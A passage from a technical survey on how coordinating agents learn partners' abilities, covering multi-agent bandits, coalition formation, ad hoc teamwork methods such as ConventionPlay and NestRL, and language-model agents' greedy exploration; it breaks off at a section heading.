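Agents who knew everyone's type from the start earned 258,726 on average. VPI earned 67% of that when agents began with uniform beliefs about quality and 76.6% when they began with misinformed ones. No other rule exceeded 51.7%. The misinformed beliefs were not much worse than the uniform ones, since they gave each partner's true quality level a probability of 0.3, compared with one-third or one-quarter under uniform beliefs. This makes VPI's better result with them less odd, but it also means the experiment is only a mild test of how VPI copes with a bad prior.

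In most cases, VPI agents earned these rewards without becoming much more certain about their partners' types, so their final uncertainty would have been a poor measure of how well they explored.

The most-likely-type rule also did quite well here, although it ignores what an action might reveal. A small change in belief can change which type is most probable. The agent then treats the new type as fact and may want a different company, so it tries many partners without planning to. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier call this crude exploration and say it worked because the agents already knew each other's roles, only three or four quality levels remained in doubt, and a company's profits could be quite a clear sign of its quality. They consider such conditions unlikely in practice. The rule also tries a partner only if the partner's most probable type is attractive enough, which is why it never gave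 partner B a task.

Both lookahead rules earned little overall, which Chalkiadakis and Boutilier attribute to poor predictions of which agreements the agents would reach. Near the end of the runs, these rules were generally earning about as much as the better ones, so much of their shortfall came from a slow start. A lookahead run could also take more than 25 hours, compared with about 700 seconds at most for VPI, which does not need to predict negotiations.

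The second experiment tested whether agents could use what they had learned about partners in a new task. Five agents played outlaws, each of a different type, and began with uniform beliefs about one another's types. For 400 rounds they faced two petty crimes in turn. These favored gangs of two, so the agents could learn about partners while earning, much as workload rules can force exploration. In the last 100 rounds they could also rob a train. If "the Good", "the Bad" and "the Ugly" robbed it together, they had an 85% chance of a large payoff.

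| Rule | Reward in the final stage |
|---|---|
| VPI | 154,572 |
| Myopic | 66,051 |
| One-step lookahead | 5,651 |
| VPI combined with lookahead | 3,088 |
| Most likely type | roughly 500 to 600 |

The last figure follows from Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's comparison, in which the two lookahead rules collected about ten and six times as much as the most-likely-type rule. They describe the agents using that rule as "utterly confused by the setup". A likely reason is that mistakes were harder to correct than in the first experiment, where an agent that took an average programmer for a good one would soon suspect its error from disappointing profits. An agent that mistook one outlaw for another could not easily tell from the result of a petty crime which member of the gang it had misjudged.

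The lookahead rules failed for a different reason. Agents did not know which crime was coming next, and the lookahead calculation was wrongly based on the current one returning. In a similar experiment where agents knew the next round's tasks in advance, both lookahead rules did much better, and the combined rule outperformed the myopic one. VPI was less exposed to errors about the next task because it concentrates on partners' types, which stay the same across tasks.

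All the agents in a run used the same rule, so the experiments do not show what would happen to one VPI agent among myopic ones. Its partners might turn down the trial jobs it proposed.

### When moving together makes a team worse

Taylor, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *When Should There Be a "Me" in "Team"?*, found that closer coordination can hurt a team that does not know its rewards, even when communication is free. They called this loss the *team uncertainty penalty*.

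The main example is a group of mobile robots that form a wireless network. Each link's signal strength depends on the exact positions of the two robots it connects. Even a short move changes the strength unpredictably, so its value at a new pair of positions is unknown until the robots are there. Only the general distribution of strengths is known beforehand. The goal is to get the highest total signal strength over a fixed number of rounds, which is too few to try every combination of positions.

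In the single-move version of the method, a robot moves if it could gain the most in its neighborhood, and its neighbors stay put. In the pair version, two neighboring robots can move in the same round.

Taylor and colleagues first gave the algorithms all the signal strengths. Joint moves by pairs of robots then beat single moves, both on chains, where each robot has at most two neighbors, and on networks where every robot is linked to every other. When the strengths were hidden, the best-performing algorithms did better with single moves on sparse networks such as chains. Pairs still did better on dense networks, where most robots are linked to each other. The comparison showed that the problem was the missing information, not joint moves as such.

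Alfeld, Taylor and colleagues (2010), in *Towards a Theoretic Understanding of DCEE*, repeated the hidden-strength comparison with five physical robots. DCEE stands for distributed coordination of exploration and exploitation, the general form of the problem. Over ten trials per setting, single moves did better on a chain, and pairs did better when every robot was linked to every other. The result for the fully connected network is less clear because the single-move trials happened to start with a stronger total signal than the pair trials (574 on average, against 506), which left less room for improvement.

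### Why joint moves lose their advantage

A case adapted from Alfeld and colleagues shows how hidden rewards can remove the benefit of moving together. Two robots share one link, and each combination of positions has a strength drawn at random between 0 and 100. After three rounds in which both may move, each robot can be in any of four positions, which makes 16 combinations. If only one may move per round, the pair can reach 10 of these.

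Robots that know every combination's strength can go straight to the best one within reach. Its expected strength is 94 with joint moves and 91 with single moves. If the strengths are hidden, the robots learn about a combination only by trying it. Each move reveals one new strength, whether one robot moves or both do. After three moves they have seen four strengths, including the one they started with, and the best of them averages 80 with either kind of move, so moving together no longer helps.

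It can also do harm on a larger network. Suppose four robots in a chain have links of strength 90, 10 and 90. If one of the middle robots moves, it replaces the weak link and one strong link with new random values, which average 50 each, so the expected total stays at 190. If both middle robots move, they replace all three links, and the expected total falls to 150.

An optimistic rule can still prefer the joint move. Any new link might reach 100, so a middle robot could gain up to 100 on its own, while the pair could gain up to 110. Robots that knew the strengths would move together only to better positions. Without that knowledge, the pair risks two good links to repair one bad one, and both robots must move back to restore the old links.

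This does not explain why dense networks are different, since joint moves disturb good links there too. Alfeld and colleagues suggest looking at the largest number of robots that can move in one round, which they call *L-movement*. With single moves, no two neighbors can move in the same round. Robots on a chain can still explore in several places at once, but in a fully connected network all robots are neighbors, so only one can move.

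| Network | Most robots that can move at once: single moves | Most robots that can move at once: pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Fully connected, 5 robots | 1 | 2 |
| Chain of 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Fully connected, 10 robots | 1 | 2 |

The rows for five robots come from Alfeld and colleagues, and the same counting rule gives the rows for ten. Allowing pairs doubles the number of robots that can explore at once in a fully connected network, but increases it by only 40% in a chain of ten.

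To find out how much extra movement is worth, Alfeld and colleagues assigned random link strengths to a ring and a fully connected network, then calculated the best total reward the robots could reach after each round. Allowing two robots to move at once instead of one made a large difference. Allowing a third made a smaller difference, and a fourth and fifth added very little. This suggests that pairs should help much more on a dense network than on a sparse one. It also suggests that groups of three should do about as well as pairs on a ring of five, because at most three robots can move at once with either group size. Alfeld and colleagues report seeing this too.

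Their calculation assumes that robots know every reward within reach, but the penalty appears only when they do not. It also predicts a small benefit from pairs on sparse networks, where the experiments found a loss. Adding the risk to good links explains the results more fully. In a dense network, faster exploration can outweigh the damage to those links, but in a sparse one, robots explore quickly enough with single moves that the damage may be the larger effect. The four-robot example makes this plausible, but the experiments did not measure the two effects separately.

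Before it starts, a team can count how many members could explore at once with and without joint moves. If joint moves would barely increase that number, letting members act individually is safer while rewards are unknown.

### Matching on learned preferences

In a matching market, a central platform can decide who works with whom. Suppose three clients each need one of three specialists, X, Y and Z. Their true preferences are:

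| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Client 2 | Y | X | Z |
| Client 3 | Z | X | Y |
| Specialist X | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 1 |
| Specialist Y | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 |
| Specialist Z | Client 3 | Client 1 | Client 2 |

A matching is *stable* if no client and specialist would both rather have each other than the partners they got. The Gale–Shapley algorithm always finds one. Each client asks its first choice, each specialist provisionally keeps the best client who has asked, and rejected clients ask the next specialist on their lists until everyone has a partner. If clients know their preferences, the algorithm gives every client the best partner it could have in any stable matching. Here, all three clients get their first choice.

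Now suppose the clients have to learn how good the specialists are by working with them. Client 3 had a lucky first job with X and wrongly ranks X above Z. The algorithm then goes as follows:

1. Clients 1 and 3 both ask X, who keeps client 3. Client 2 asks Y.
2. Client 1 asks Y, who prefers client 1 and drops client 2.
3. Client 2 asks X, who prefers client 2 and drops client 3.
4. Client 3 asks Z, who accepts.

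Client 3 ends up with Z, its true first choice, and loses nothing. Clients 1 and 2 rank everyone correctly, but each gets its second choice. Client 3 never works with X, so it gets no result that could correct its ranking, and the same matching repeats in the next round. With the plug-in rule, a single lucky result can lock the market into this matching, and the regret of clients 1 and 2 then grows linearly.

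A coordinator who chooses alone corrects an overestimate by trying the overrated option. In a matching market, an overestimate can last forever, because an agent who keeps asking for an overrated partner may be rejected every time and so never learn that partner's true ability.

*Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2020) studies this kind of market when specialists' preferences are known and clients must learn their own. If clients rank specialists by upper confidence bounds, each client's regret grows only logarithmically when measured against its worst partner in any stable matching, but can grow linearly when measured against its best. The matching in the example is stable, so clients 1 and 2 have no regret by the first measure but incur some in every round by the second.

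Optimism can even prolong the error. Client 3 has little data on X, so X keeps a large bonus and stays at the top of client 3's list. As long as the other two clients rank the specialists correctly, client 3 keeps asking for X and being turned away.

The platform can avoid this by making the assignments itself at first. In the explore-then-commit version, it rotates all the clients through all the specialists for a fixed number of rounds, then runs the matching algorithm on the clients' rankings. Regret against the best stable partner is logarithmic, but to choose the right number of rounds, the platform needs to know the smallest gap between preferences.

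### Teammates who see different results

Teammates with the same goal can also get in each other's way if they see different results. Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues (2021), in *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams*, study this with a person and a robot who make burgers together. The person chooses whether patty or cheese goes on first, and at the same moment the robot chooses tomato or lettuce for the next layer. With the success rates from one of their simulations, the problem looks like this:

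| | Robot chooses tomato | Robot chooses lettuce |
|---|---|---|
| Person chooses patty | 80% | 40% |
| Person chooses cheese | 20% | 60% |

The person and the robot each see what the other chose but cannot ask about the results. The person sees every satisfied customer, but the robot's faulty sensor misses half of them, and the robot counts those it misses as dissatisfied.

Each partner can calculate upper confidence bounds for all four burgers, pick the burger with the highest bound and make its own half. This works if both partners see every result, because they then have the same data, pick the same burger and behave like a single learner with logarithmic regret.

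If the robot misses some results, its estimates diverge from the person's. The person may aim for patty and tomato while the robot aims for cheese and lettuce. The result is patty and lettuce, a 40% burger that neither wanted. From the customer's reaction, they learn about that burger but not about the two they disagree on, so they may make the same mistake next time. Each rule explores well on its own, but the partners must cooperate to make the burgers that would settle their disagreement.

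With enough data, the robot would still rank the four burgers correctly, because the faulty sensor halves all of its estimated success rates. But this also halves the differences between burgers, so the robot needs about four times as many trials to detect them.

In simulations, both this approach and a similar one based on Thompson sampling had linear regret. As a solution, Bıyık and colleagues propose giving the partners different roles. The partner who sees more of the results is the *leader* and uses ordinary upper confidence bounds. The other, the *follower*, predicts the leader's next choice from the leader's recent choices, then selects the best response to that prediction, also using upper confidence bounds.

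If the person has mostly been choosing patty, the robot compares tomato and lettuce only in combination with patty and learns that tomato is better. The person can then see how good patty is with the right second layer. Bıyık and colleagues prove that regret is logarithmic when the leader makes each choice twice in a row and the follower expects the last choice to be repeated, which makes the follower's prediction correct at least half the time. In their simulations, regret was also sublinear without the repetition and with up to four agents, each predicting the choices of those who saw more.

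Only one partner in a pair should adapt in this way. If both tried to match the other's last choice, they could keep swapping choices instead of settling on the same one.

People also did better with a robot that followed. In the burger experiment, 58 participants made 20 burgers with each version, most of them through an online interface. They satisfied an average of 13.5 customers with the follower and 12.7 with the ordinary robot. In a longer experiment, 24 people played 2-by-2 grids of slot machines. They chose the row, and an AI partner that saw 40% of the wins chose the column. Over 25,000 plays with each version, participants won an average of 18,826 coins with the follower and 17,717 with the ordinary partner. But they tended to think they would have won more by playing alone.

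The follower's success depends on a leader that explores. Bıyık and colleagues also paired the follower with a simulated leader that used the knowledge gradient, the one-step rule that can leave a new option untried when a single result would not change which option looks best. They chose this leader because, among the algorithms tested in an earlier study, the knowledge gradient came closest to how people play bandit problems. Regret grew linearly no matter how much of the leader's history the follower took into account. Even a follower that predicts the leader's choices correctly cannot help the team find a better burger if the leader never chooses that burger's first layer.

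## Working with a single unfamiliar partner

The robot in the burger experiment did well by following the person's choices, but only when the person explored. Agents built for ad hoc teamwork also usually learn to follow, because their training doesn't reward anything else. Such an agent has one partner it cannot replace, so it can either adopt the partner's way of working or find out whether the partner is capable of a better one.

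### How training produces followers

Designers usually start by building a varied set of partner programs, for example by training many agents from different random starting points. They then train one agent to earn the highest average reward with partners drawn at random from that set. This agent has a memory, so it can learn to recognize a partner from its first few moves and adapt to it.

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) identifies a flaw in this method. Each partner in the set has learned a single *convention*, a way of working that succeeds only if both sides follow it, like driving on the right. It keeps to this convention whatever the agent does. The agent therefore learns to adopt any convention it meets, however poor, and never tests whether the partner would switch to a better one.

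Suppose an agent and its partner cook 20 dishes together. A dish earns 10 points if both follow recipe X, 6 points if both follow recipe Y, and nothing if they follow different recipes. The partner starts with Y. If the agent also follows Y from the start, the team earns 20 × 6 = 120 points.

The agent could instead make X for the first three dishes, which would earn nothing. Suppose a flexible partner would then switch to X, for a total of 17 × 10 = 170. A fixed partner would stay with Y, so the agent would go back to Y and the team would earn 17 × 6 = 102. The test gains 50 points with a flexible partner and loses 18 with a fixed one. It raises the average total if more than 18/68, or about 26%, of partners are flexible.

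If every training partner is fixed, the test loses 18 points every time, so the agent learns not to use it. The set of training partners acts as the agent's prior belief, and this set gives flexible partners a probability of zero. Adding more fixed partners, however varied, does not help. Fictitious Co-Play, a widely used version of the method, adds half-trained copies of each partner so that the agent also meets weak ones, but these copies are fixed too.

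### Training with partners of limited flexibility

ConventionPlay adds flexible partners to the training set in five steps:

1. Train 30 or 40 agents separately, each by playing with a copy of itself. Each agent settles on one convention.
2. Pair every agent with every other and record the average score of each pair in a table.
3. Use the table to sort the agents into conventions.
4. Choose a *capability set*, which contains more than one convention but not all of them. Train a new partner to work well with agents that follow any convention in the set. Repeat with other sets.
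5. Train the final agent with a mixture of the fixed agents from step 1 and the flexible partners from step 4.

In the cooking example, suppose agents P and Q make recipe X, and agents R and S make recipe Y. The table of pairwise scores is then:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Sriraman and colleagues try two ways of sorting. *Spectral clustering* groups agents whose rows are similar, so it puts P with Q and R with S. *Matrix factorization* looks for a small set of numbers that can reproduce the table. It approximates the score of agents *i* and *j* as

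Σ *Z_is* × *W_s* × *Z_js*,

where the sum runs over the conventions *s*. *Z_is* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly agent *i* belongs to convention *s*, and *W_s* is what that convention earns when both agents follow it. For P and Q this gives 1 × 10 × 1 = 10, and for P and R it gives zero. Both methods need to know the number of conventions, which the designers set from their knowledge of the task.

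Sorting also helps correct an unbalanced training set, since agents that train separately tend to find the easiest conventions. In one test, four conventions earned the same reward but had 1, 1, 2 and 6 compatible actions, and most agents settled on the one with 6. Giving each convention equal weight in training raised the final agent's score by about 40% when its partners were spread evenly over the four.

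Because flexible partners' capability sets are limited, the agent must find out both whether its partner is flexible and which conventions that partner can follow. If every flexible partner could follow every convention, the agent would only need to identify a partner as flexible before leading it to the best one. Training rewards only the team's score, with no bonus for probing. The agent learns to seek information by probing because this leads to better conventions, even though it never calculates what the information is worth.

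### What probing gained and lost

Sriraman and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In each of the 20 rounds of the matching game, two agents each choose one of eight actions and score only if they choose the same one. In the rendezvous task, they have to meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, they build an object together using one of five manufacturing methods, and only the agent holding the object can work on it.

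The table shows results for the versions in which every convention has a different value. Scores are percentages of the highest reward in each task, which many partners cannot reach because of their limits. Each cell gives ConventionPlay's score with spectral clustering, followed by the best score among seven alternatives.

| Task | Fixed partners | Trained flexible partners | Hand-coded flexible partners |
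|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 36.6 / 37.4 | 52.6 / 48.1 | 17.2 / 15.9 |
| Rendezvous | 60.6 / 56.5 | 66.1 / 53.7 | 36.6 / 27.9 |
| Task-Relay | 44.7 / 44.3 | 53.7 / 14.5 | 58.6 / 24.8 |

In the matching game, when a fixed partner kept choosing the least valuable action, most of the alternatives matched it within one to three rounds. ConventionPlay first probed with other actions for three to six rounds. Sriraman and colleagues also tested partners that adapted for a set number of rounds and then stopped. ConventionPlay did slightly worse than the leading alternatives with partners that barely adapted, but its advantage grew as partners adapted for longer.

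They put the loss with fixed partners at 0–5%, but some of their detailed results show larger losses. In a version of Task-Relay where only some methods were better than others, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 and the best alternative scored 81.3, although ConventionPlay's score varied by about 6 points between training runs. The loss in the matching game also looks larger if each score is divided by the most the agent could have earned with that partner, which gives ConventionPlay 86% and Fictitious Co-Play 95%. Average reward gives little weight to partners with poor conventions, and the agent has the most reason to keep testing with those partners.

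ConventionPlay does better with flexible partners probably in part because it will choose a method first. In Task-Relay, two adaptive agents can get stuck waiting for each other to choose. SyKLRBR, an earlier approach that trains with partners able to adapt to every convention, scored only about 9% with flexible partners even when all five methods earned the same, while ConventionPlay scored 83%. No method was better than the others in that version, so finding better conventions can't explain the difference.

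Fictitious Co-Play is a more informative comparison because it also scored 83% when all methods were equal. Its score fell to 14.5% when the methods had different values, though this result varied greatly between training runs.

### Holding an ingredient as a question

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studies a kitchen where two cooks must agree on one of three recipes without talking. Each recipe needs one ingredient from each cook. Probing the partner can waste much less than ruining three dishes.

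NestRL also trains agents in layers. Partners first learn to work with fixed, hand-designed cooks. The final agent then learns to work with those partners, which no longer learn but still react to its actions. This is more complicated than training both sides at the same time, but agents trained together tend to develop private signals. In one comparison, agents trained together succeeded every time with their training partners but only about 19% of the time with others.

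Because the hand-designed cooks never changed recipe, the partners learned to wait and see what the other cook was making. The final agent trained with partners that waited, so it learned to go first. Its next action depended on what those partners could cook.

When every partner could make every recipe, the agent led. It picked up its first ingredient at about the fourth step, and when it led, its partner adopted its recipe 84% of the time. The agent had no need to probe its partner's abilities, because nothing it could learn about them would have changed its choice.

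When partners could make only some of the recipes, the agent picked up one ingredient and held it. If the partner could make that recipe, it fetched the matching ingredient after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 if it could not. The agent could still change recipes while it waited, so a wrong guess lost time but did not spoil a dish. This behavior emerged, without anyone programming it, because partners differed in ways that mattered for the choice of recipe.

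With these partners, NestRL succeeded in 77% of episodes and five alternatives in 28–41%. The alternatives were trained with fixed partners and also had different designs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of layered training. In a fairer test, with partners who could cook everything, Biswas and colleagues gave every design the layered training, and every success rate rose. One design went from 35% to 92%, and NestRL's own went from 63% to 82%.

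The agent was better at testing its partner's abilities than at using what it learned. When it held an ingredient that did not suit its partner, it switched to a suitable recipe 61% of the time. It succeeded in only 21% of the episodes where it switched and in none where it did not, so it recovered from a wrong first guess in about 13% of cases. If these figures and the 77% come from the same kind of episodes, its first guess was wrong at most about a quarter of the time. Each round consisted of five episodes with the same partner, so the agent may often have known a suitable recipe from earlier in the round.

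NestRL also worked better with people than PACE, the strongest alternative. In a study with 25 participants, teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. Over the five episodes of a round, the success rate rose with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE.

### Learning only from what the partner happens to do

An agent can also gradually learn a partner's abilities without testing anything. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) describes a robot that tidies a home with a person. The person either has or lacks each of 20 abilities, such as picking up objects in the bedroom. These abilities stay the same from task to task, so what the robot learns while putting away the dishes can help when it later has to move a blanket.

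After each task, the robot does the following:

1. It draws 500 possible lists of the person's abilities.
2. For each list, it plans how the team would have done the task.
3. It keeps the lists whose plans resemble what the team actually did.
4. It credits the person with every ability that appears in more than half of the lists kept so far, and plans the next task as if this estimate were correct.

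Step 4 is a plug-in rule. The robot learns from whatever the tasks reveal, but it never assigns a job to find out whether the person can do it. The method still worked well in simulations, where the estimated abilities were almost entirely correct after five tasks.

The simulated person makes this possible by knowing both sides' abilities and correcting the robot whenever its action conflicts with the best joint plan. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the person cannot pick up plates, and goes to fetch them itself. The person stops it and picks up the plates, and the robot learns that the person can do so. If the person were too polite to object, the robot would keep fetching the plates. The team would still finish every task, so the robot might never discover its mistake. Learning this way also takes effort from the person, who initially had to correct about three-quarters of the robot's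 actions.

Real people's abilities are harder to infer, because someone who leaves a heavy box for the robot may be unable to lift it or may prefer to do something else. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 kitchen games played by 15 people who were barred from using some of ten abilities. The basic method often failed to find any list of abilities whose plan resembled what a person did. A more tolerant version, which compares each person's actions with many possible plans for each list, got 29%, 39% and 27% of abilities wrong for the three kinds of restriction.

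Those figures are clearly better than the basic method's 49%, 75% and 46%, but they are still weak. For two of the three kinds of restriction, people lacked three of the ten abilities. In those cases, a robot that assumed everyone could do everything would have misjudged 30% of abilities, almost the same share as the tolerant version. Asking a person to chop an onion would distinguish inability from preference much faster than watching more games, but the method cannot choose such a test.

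Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, examined when agents come to track a partner's abilities. They trained simple neural networks with memory to make soup with partners who differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve. The agent could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do. The training did not explicitly reward the agent for remembering the partner's speeds.

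The researchers then tried to read those speeds from the network's memory. They did no better than chance at the start of an episode, but their accuracy rose as the agent and its partner worked. Agents that could not assign jobs stored some information about the partner, but much less. These agents have less use for their partner's speeds, so training does less to make them store that information.

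The study does not show whether the agents sought this information. An agent could have assigned jobs to test a partner's abilities, since telling a partner to serve soup reveals how quickly the partner serves. But the experiments did not distinguish such assignments from ordinary ones.

In one experiment, the agent adapted to a new partner, but it could have done so without deliberate probing. Halfway through an episode, the researchers replaced a partner who was fast at preparing ingredients with one who was fast at serving. Soup production dropped and then recovered as the agent gave the new partner more serving work. Because the partner had mostly been preparing ingredients when the change came, the agent could see that work slow down. A harder test of exploration would leave the partner's speed at its current job unchanged and improve its speed at the other one. Production would not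 fall, and only an agent that occasionally gave the partner the other job would discover the improvement.

### Choosing an action for what it shows the partner

The agent can also give information to the partner, as in the earlier bandit problem with a teacher and a learner. In *To Teach or not to Teach?*, Stone and Kraus (2010) work out when teaching is worthwhile. In their example, two robots take turns collecting cans from beaches.

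The learner is an old robot that nobody can reprogram. It knows two beaches, north and south, and goes to the one with the higher average number of cans so far. The teacher is a new robot that can also reach a third beach, and it knows the true averages: 10 cans at the third beach, 9 at the north and 5 at the south. The old robot has visited each of its beaches once and found 6 cans at the north and 7 at the south, so it will go south next. Each robot has one trip left, and the new robot goes first.

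If the new robot goes to the third beach, the expected total is 10 + 5 = 15 cans. Suppose it goes north instead, and a trip there brings in more than 8 cans over half the time. The old robot sees the result, and if it is more than 8 cans, the north beach's average rises above 7 and the old robot goes north too. The expected total is then more than 9 + ½ × 9 + ½ × 5 = 16 cans. On average, the new robot collects one can fewer on its own trip, but the old robot collects over two more.

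Stone and Kraus also prove when teaching is pointless. The teacher should never visit the south beach, because that only adds data on the learner's worse option. It also should not teach when the learner is about to choose the north beach anyway, or when the learner still has an untried beach, because the learner will visit that beach without encouragement.

They give an exact condition for options that either succeed or fail. Let *p*\* be the success rate of the teacher's best option, *p*₁ that of the learner's better option and *p*₂ that of its worse one. With one round left, teaching pays if a single success would change the learner's choice and

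*p*\* − *p*₁ < *p*₁ × (*p*₁ − *p*₂).

The left side is what the teacher gives up, and the right side is the probability that the lesson succeeds multiplied by what the learner then gains. With rates of 70%, 60% and 20%, the teacher gives up 0.10 and the learner's expected gain is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so teaching is worthwhile.

If the learner has seen the better option fail four times in four trials and the worse one succeed once in three, one success with the better option won't change its choice, because that option's success rate would rise only to 1/5, still below 1/3. Several lessons might change it if enough rounds remain. Stone and Kraus therefore compute the best action by working backward from the last round. The computing time grows with the fifth power of the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds makes it about 32 times as long.

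An agent can also lead a partner to a better convention. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2013), in *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate*, give an example in which both sides choose at the same time and share the payoff:

| | Partner plays 0 | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 0 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent plays 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Agent plays 2 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The agent and its partner have both been playing action 0, which earns them 25 points a round. The partner always plays the best response to the agent's previous action. If the agent switches directly to action 2, they earn 0 in the next round and 40 in every round after that. If it plays action 1 first and then action 2, they earn 10 and 33 in the next two rounds, then 40 in every round after that.

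Compared with earning 40 throughout, the jump loses 40 points and the gradual route loses 30 + 7 = 37, so the gradual route is better even though it takes longer. Staying with 0 and 0 loses 15 points every round, so leading leaves the agent better off by the third round.

Both calculations are full-information rules, which assume that the agent knows exactly how its partner will react. They work well for old machines with known programs. If the agent in the last example met a partner that always played 0, the team would earn nothing as long as the agent kept playing 2. In ConventionPlay, which is designed for this uncertainty, the agent has to discover whether its partner will follow before it can lead.

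### Partners who change because of the test

Some partners react to a test in a way that makes the information useless. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, start with an extreme case:

| | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 | Bob plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible Bob plays 1 as long as Alice does, but switches permanently to 3 if she ever plays 2. Another possible Bob plays 2 as long as Alice does, but switches permanently to 3 if she ever plays 1. Alice could average 2 points per round with either if she knew which one she faced. But she must choose before she has any evidence, and a wrong first choice leaves her with 1 point per round forever. The best she can do is choose at random and keep to her choice, which gives her an expected average of 1.5 points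 per round.

A partner that never forgives would be easy to dismiss, so Loftin and Oliehoek consider partners who always give Alice another chance, which they call *open-ended*. If Alice commits to any fixed action with such a partner, her average reward eventually approaches a value that does not depend on what she did before.

Suppose, for example, that Alice's partner makes the best response to the average of all her past actions. If she has played 1 for 100 rounds, she must play 2 for 101 rounds before he follows. She earns nothing during those rounds, so a shorter test would make action 2 look worthless. Testing this partner early takes far fewer rounds. After only five rounds of playing 1, the test would have taken six.

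Loftin and Oliehoek prove that no learning algorithm can succeed with every open-ended partner. Their proof uses a game with *N* actions in which the pair scores 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise. For any algorithm Alice might use, they construct an open-ended partner with whom her average regret per round is at least

½ × ((*N* − 2)/*N* − *δ*)²,

where *δ* can be as small as they like. With ten actions the bound is about 0.32, and it approaches ½ as the number of actions grows. The partner keeps increasing the time for which Alice must commit to an action before he settles down, so she never learns what any action would earn in the long run. Her regret is therefore linear, although she may be exploring all the time.

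The theorem concerns a partner built to defeat one particular algorithm, so it may still be possible to learn about ordinary partners. But it shows that exploration needs some assumption about how partners adapt. Algorithms with good guarantees exist if the partner's behavior settles within a fixed time after any change in Alice's. Biswas and colleagues present layered training as another way to supply such an assumption, because each layer adapts only to the layer below it. An agent trained this way has no guarantee with partners who adapt differently.

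### Partners with private knowledge, and asking instead of testing

A partner who knows something the coordinator does not can also make test results misleading. Suppose half of the coordinator's tasks are easy and half are hard, but only partner B can tell which are which. B succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. B accepts the easy tasks and hands back the rest without saying why, so the coordinator sees a success rate of 90%. If the coordinator then insists that B do every task, B's rate falls to 55%, below the 60% that partner A achieves on all tasks. More data would not have exposed the error, because B did only easy tasks.

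B's private knowledge can also help the team. If B chooses first and A does whatever B declines, the team succeeds at ½ × 90% + ½ × 60% = 75% of tasks. A coordinator who recognizes refusals as information can learn something about the task from each one.

Asking directly can take even fewer steps. In their study with people, Tisnikar and colleagues displayed the robot's intended action, and participants could correct it before the robot acted. The robot could learn that its plan was mistaken without wasting a step, although the person had to pay attention. In other settings, the agent can ask what its partner is able to do.

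The value of an answer depends on how often weak partners claim to be strong. In the original example, B is strong with probability 0.4 and there are 100 tasks. Suppose a strong B always answers "yes" when asked whether it is strong, and a weak B also answers "yes" with probability *q*. A coordinator who gives all the work to B after a "yes" and to A after a "no" gains an average of

0.4 × 0.30 − 0.6 × *q* × 0.40 = 0.12 − 0.24*q*

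successes per task compared with always using A. If weak partners never exaggerate, the question is worth 12 successes, the full value of perfect information. If a quarter of them exaggerate, it is worth 6, slightly more than the single probe. If half of them do, it is worth nothing. After a "yes", B's expected success rate would then be exactly 60%, the same as A's.

Even then, the question is useful if the coordinator follows it with a test. After a "yes", B's expected success rate equals A's, so giving B the first task loses nothing on average. A success raises B's expected rate to 80%, and a failure lowers it to 30%. If the coordinator tests B only after a "yes" and then commits to the better-looking partner, the expected total is about 68.3 successes, compared with 65.8 for testing B without asking. The answer is too unreliable to determine who should get the work, but asking first lets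 the coordinator avoid testing half of the weak partners.

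## Language-model agents that must find out what other agents can do

A language model that delegates work usually reads a prompt describing the task and the other agents' results so far, then replies with the name of an agent. It doesn't keep an explicit, updated estimate of each agent's ability or get a bonus for trying agents it has rarely used, unless a developer adds these features. Whether it explores depends on what it learned in training. Most evidence on whether models explore comes from bandit problems written as text.

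### Suffix failures

A *suffix failure* occurs when a decision maker never chooses the best option from a given round to the end of the run. Average reward can hide such failures. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran several standard rules for 300 rounds on problems with five options. The greedy algorithm and Thompson sampling earned nearly the same average reward per round (1.01 and 1.00). But in 25% of its runs, the greedy algorithm never chose the best option from round 50 on, while Thompson sampling had no such runs. These failures lose more reward the longer a task lasts.

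Chen and colleagues took the measure from *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), in which Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues found that language models did not explore reliably. GPT-4 did better with certain prompts, and a summary of each option's results helped more than a raw list of past choices.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, examined why language models try too few options, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model played 64 bandit problems with ten options, for 50 rounds each. When the models reasoned in writing before each choice, the smallest tried 40% of the options on average and the other two tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. They tried hardly any new options after the first ten rounds. If the best option is equally likely to be any of the ten, a model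 that tries 65% of them misses the best one 35% of the time.

The smallest model also tended to repeat its most frequent past choice, regardless of the reward. It did so about 96% of the time when the history contained many repetitions of that choice, compared with 14% for the largest model. A small model that reads a log of past delegations might therefore favor the agent with the most entries, even if most of those entries are failures.

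### Knowing the rule and not following it

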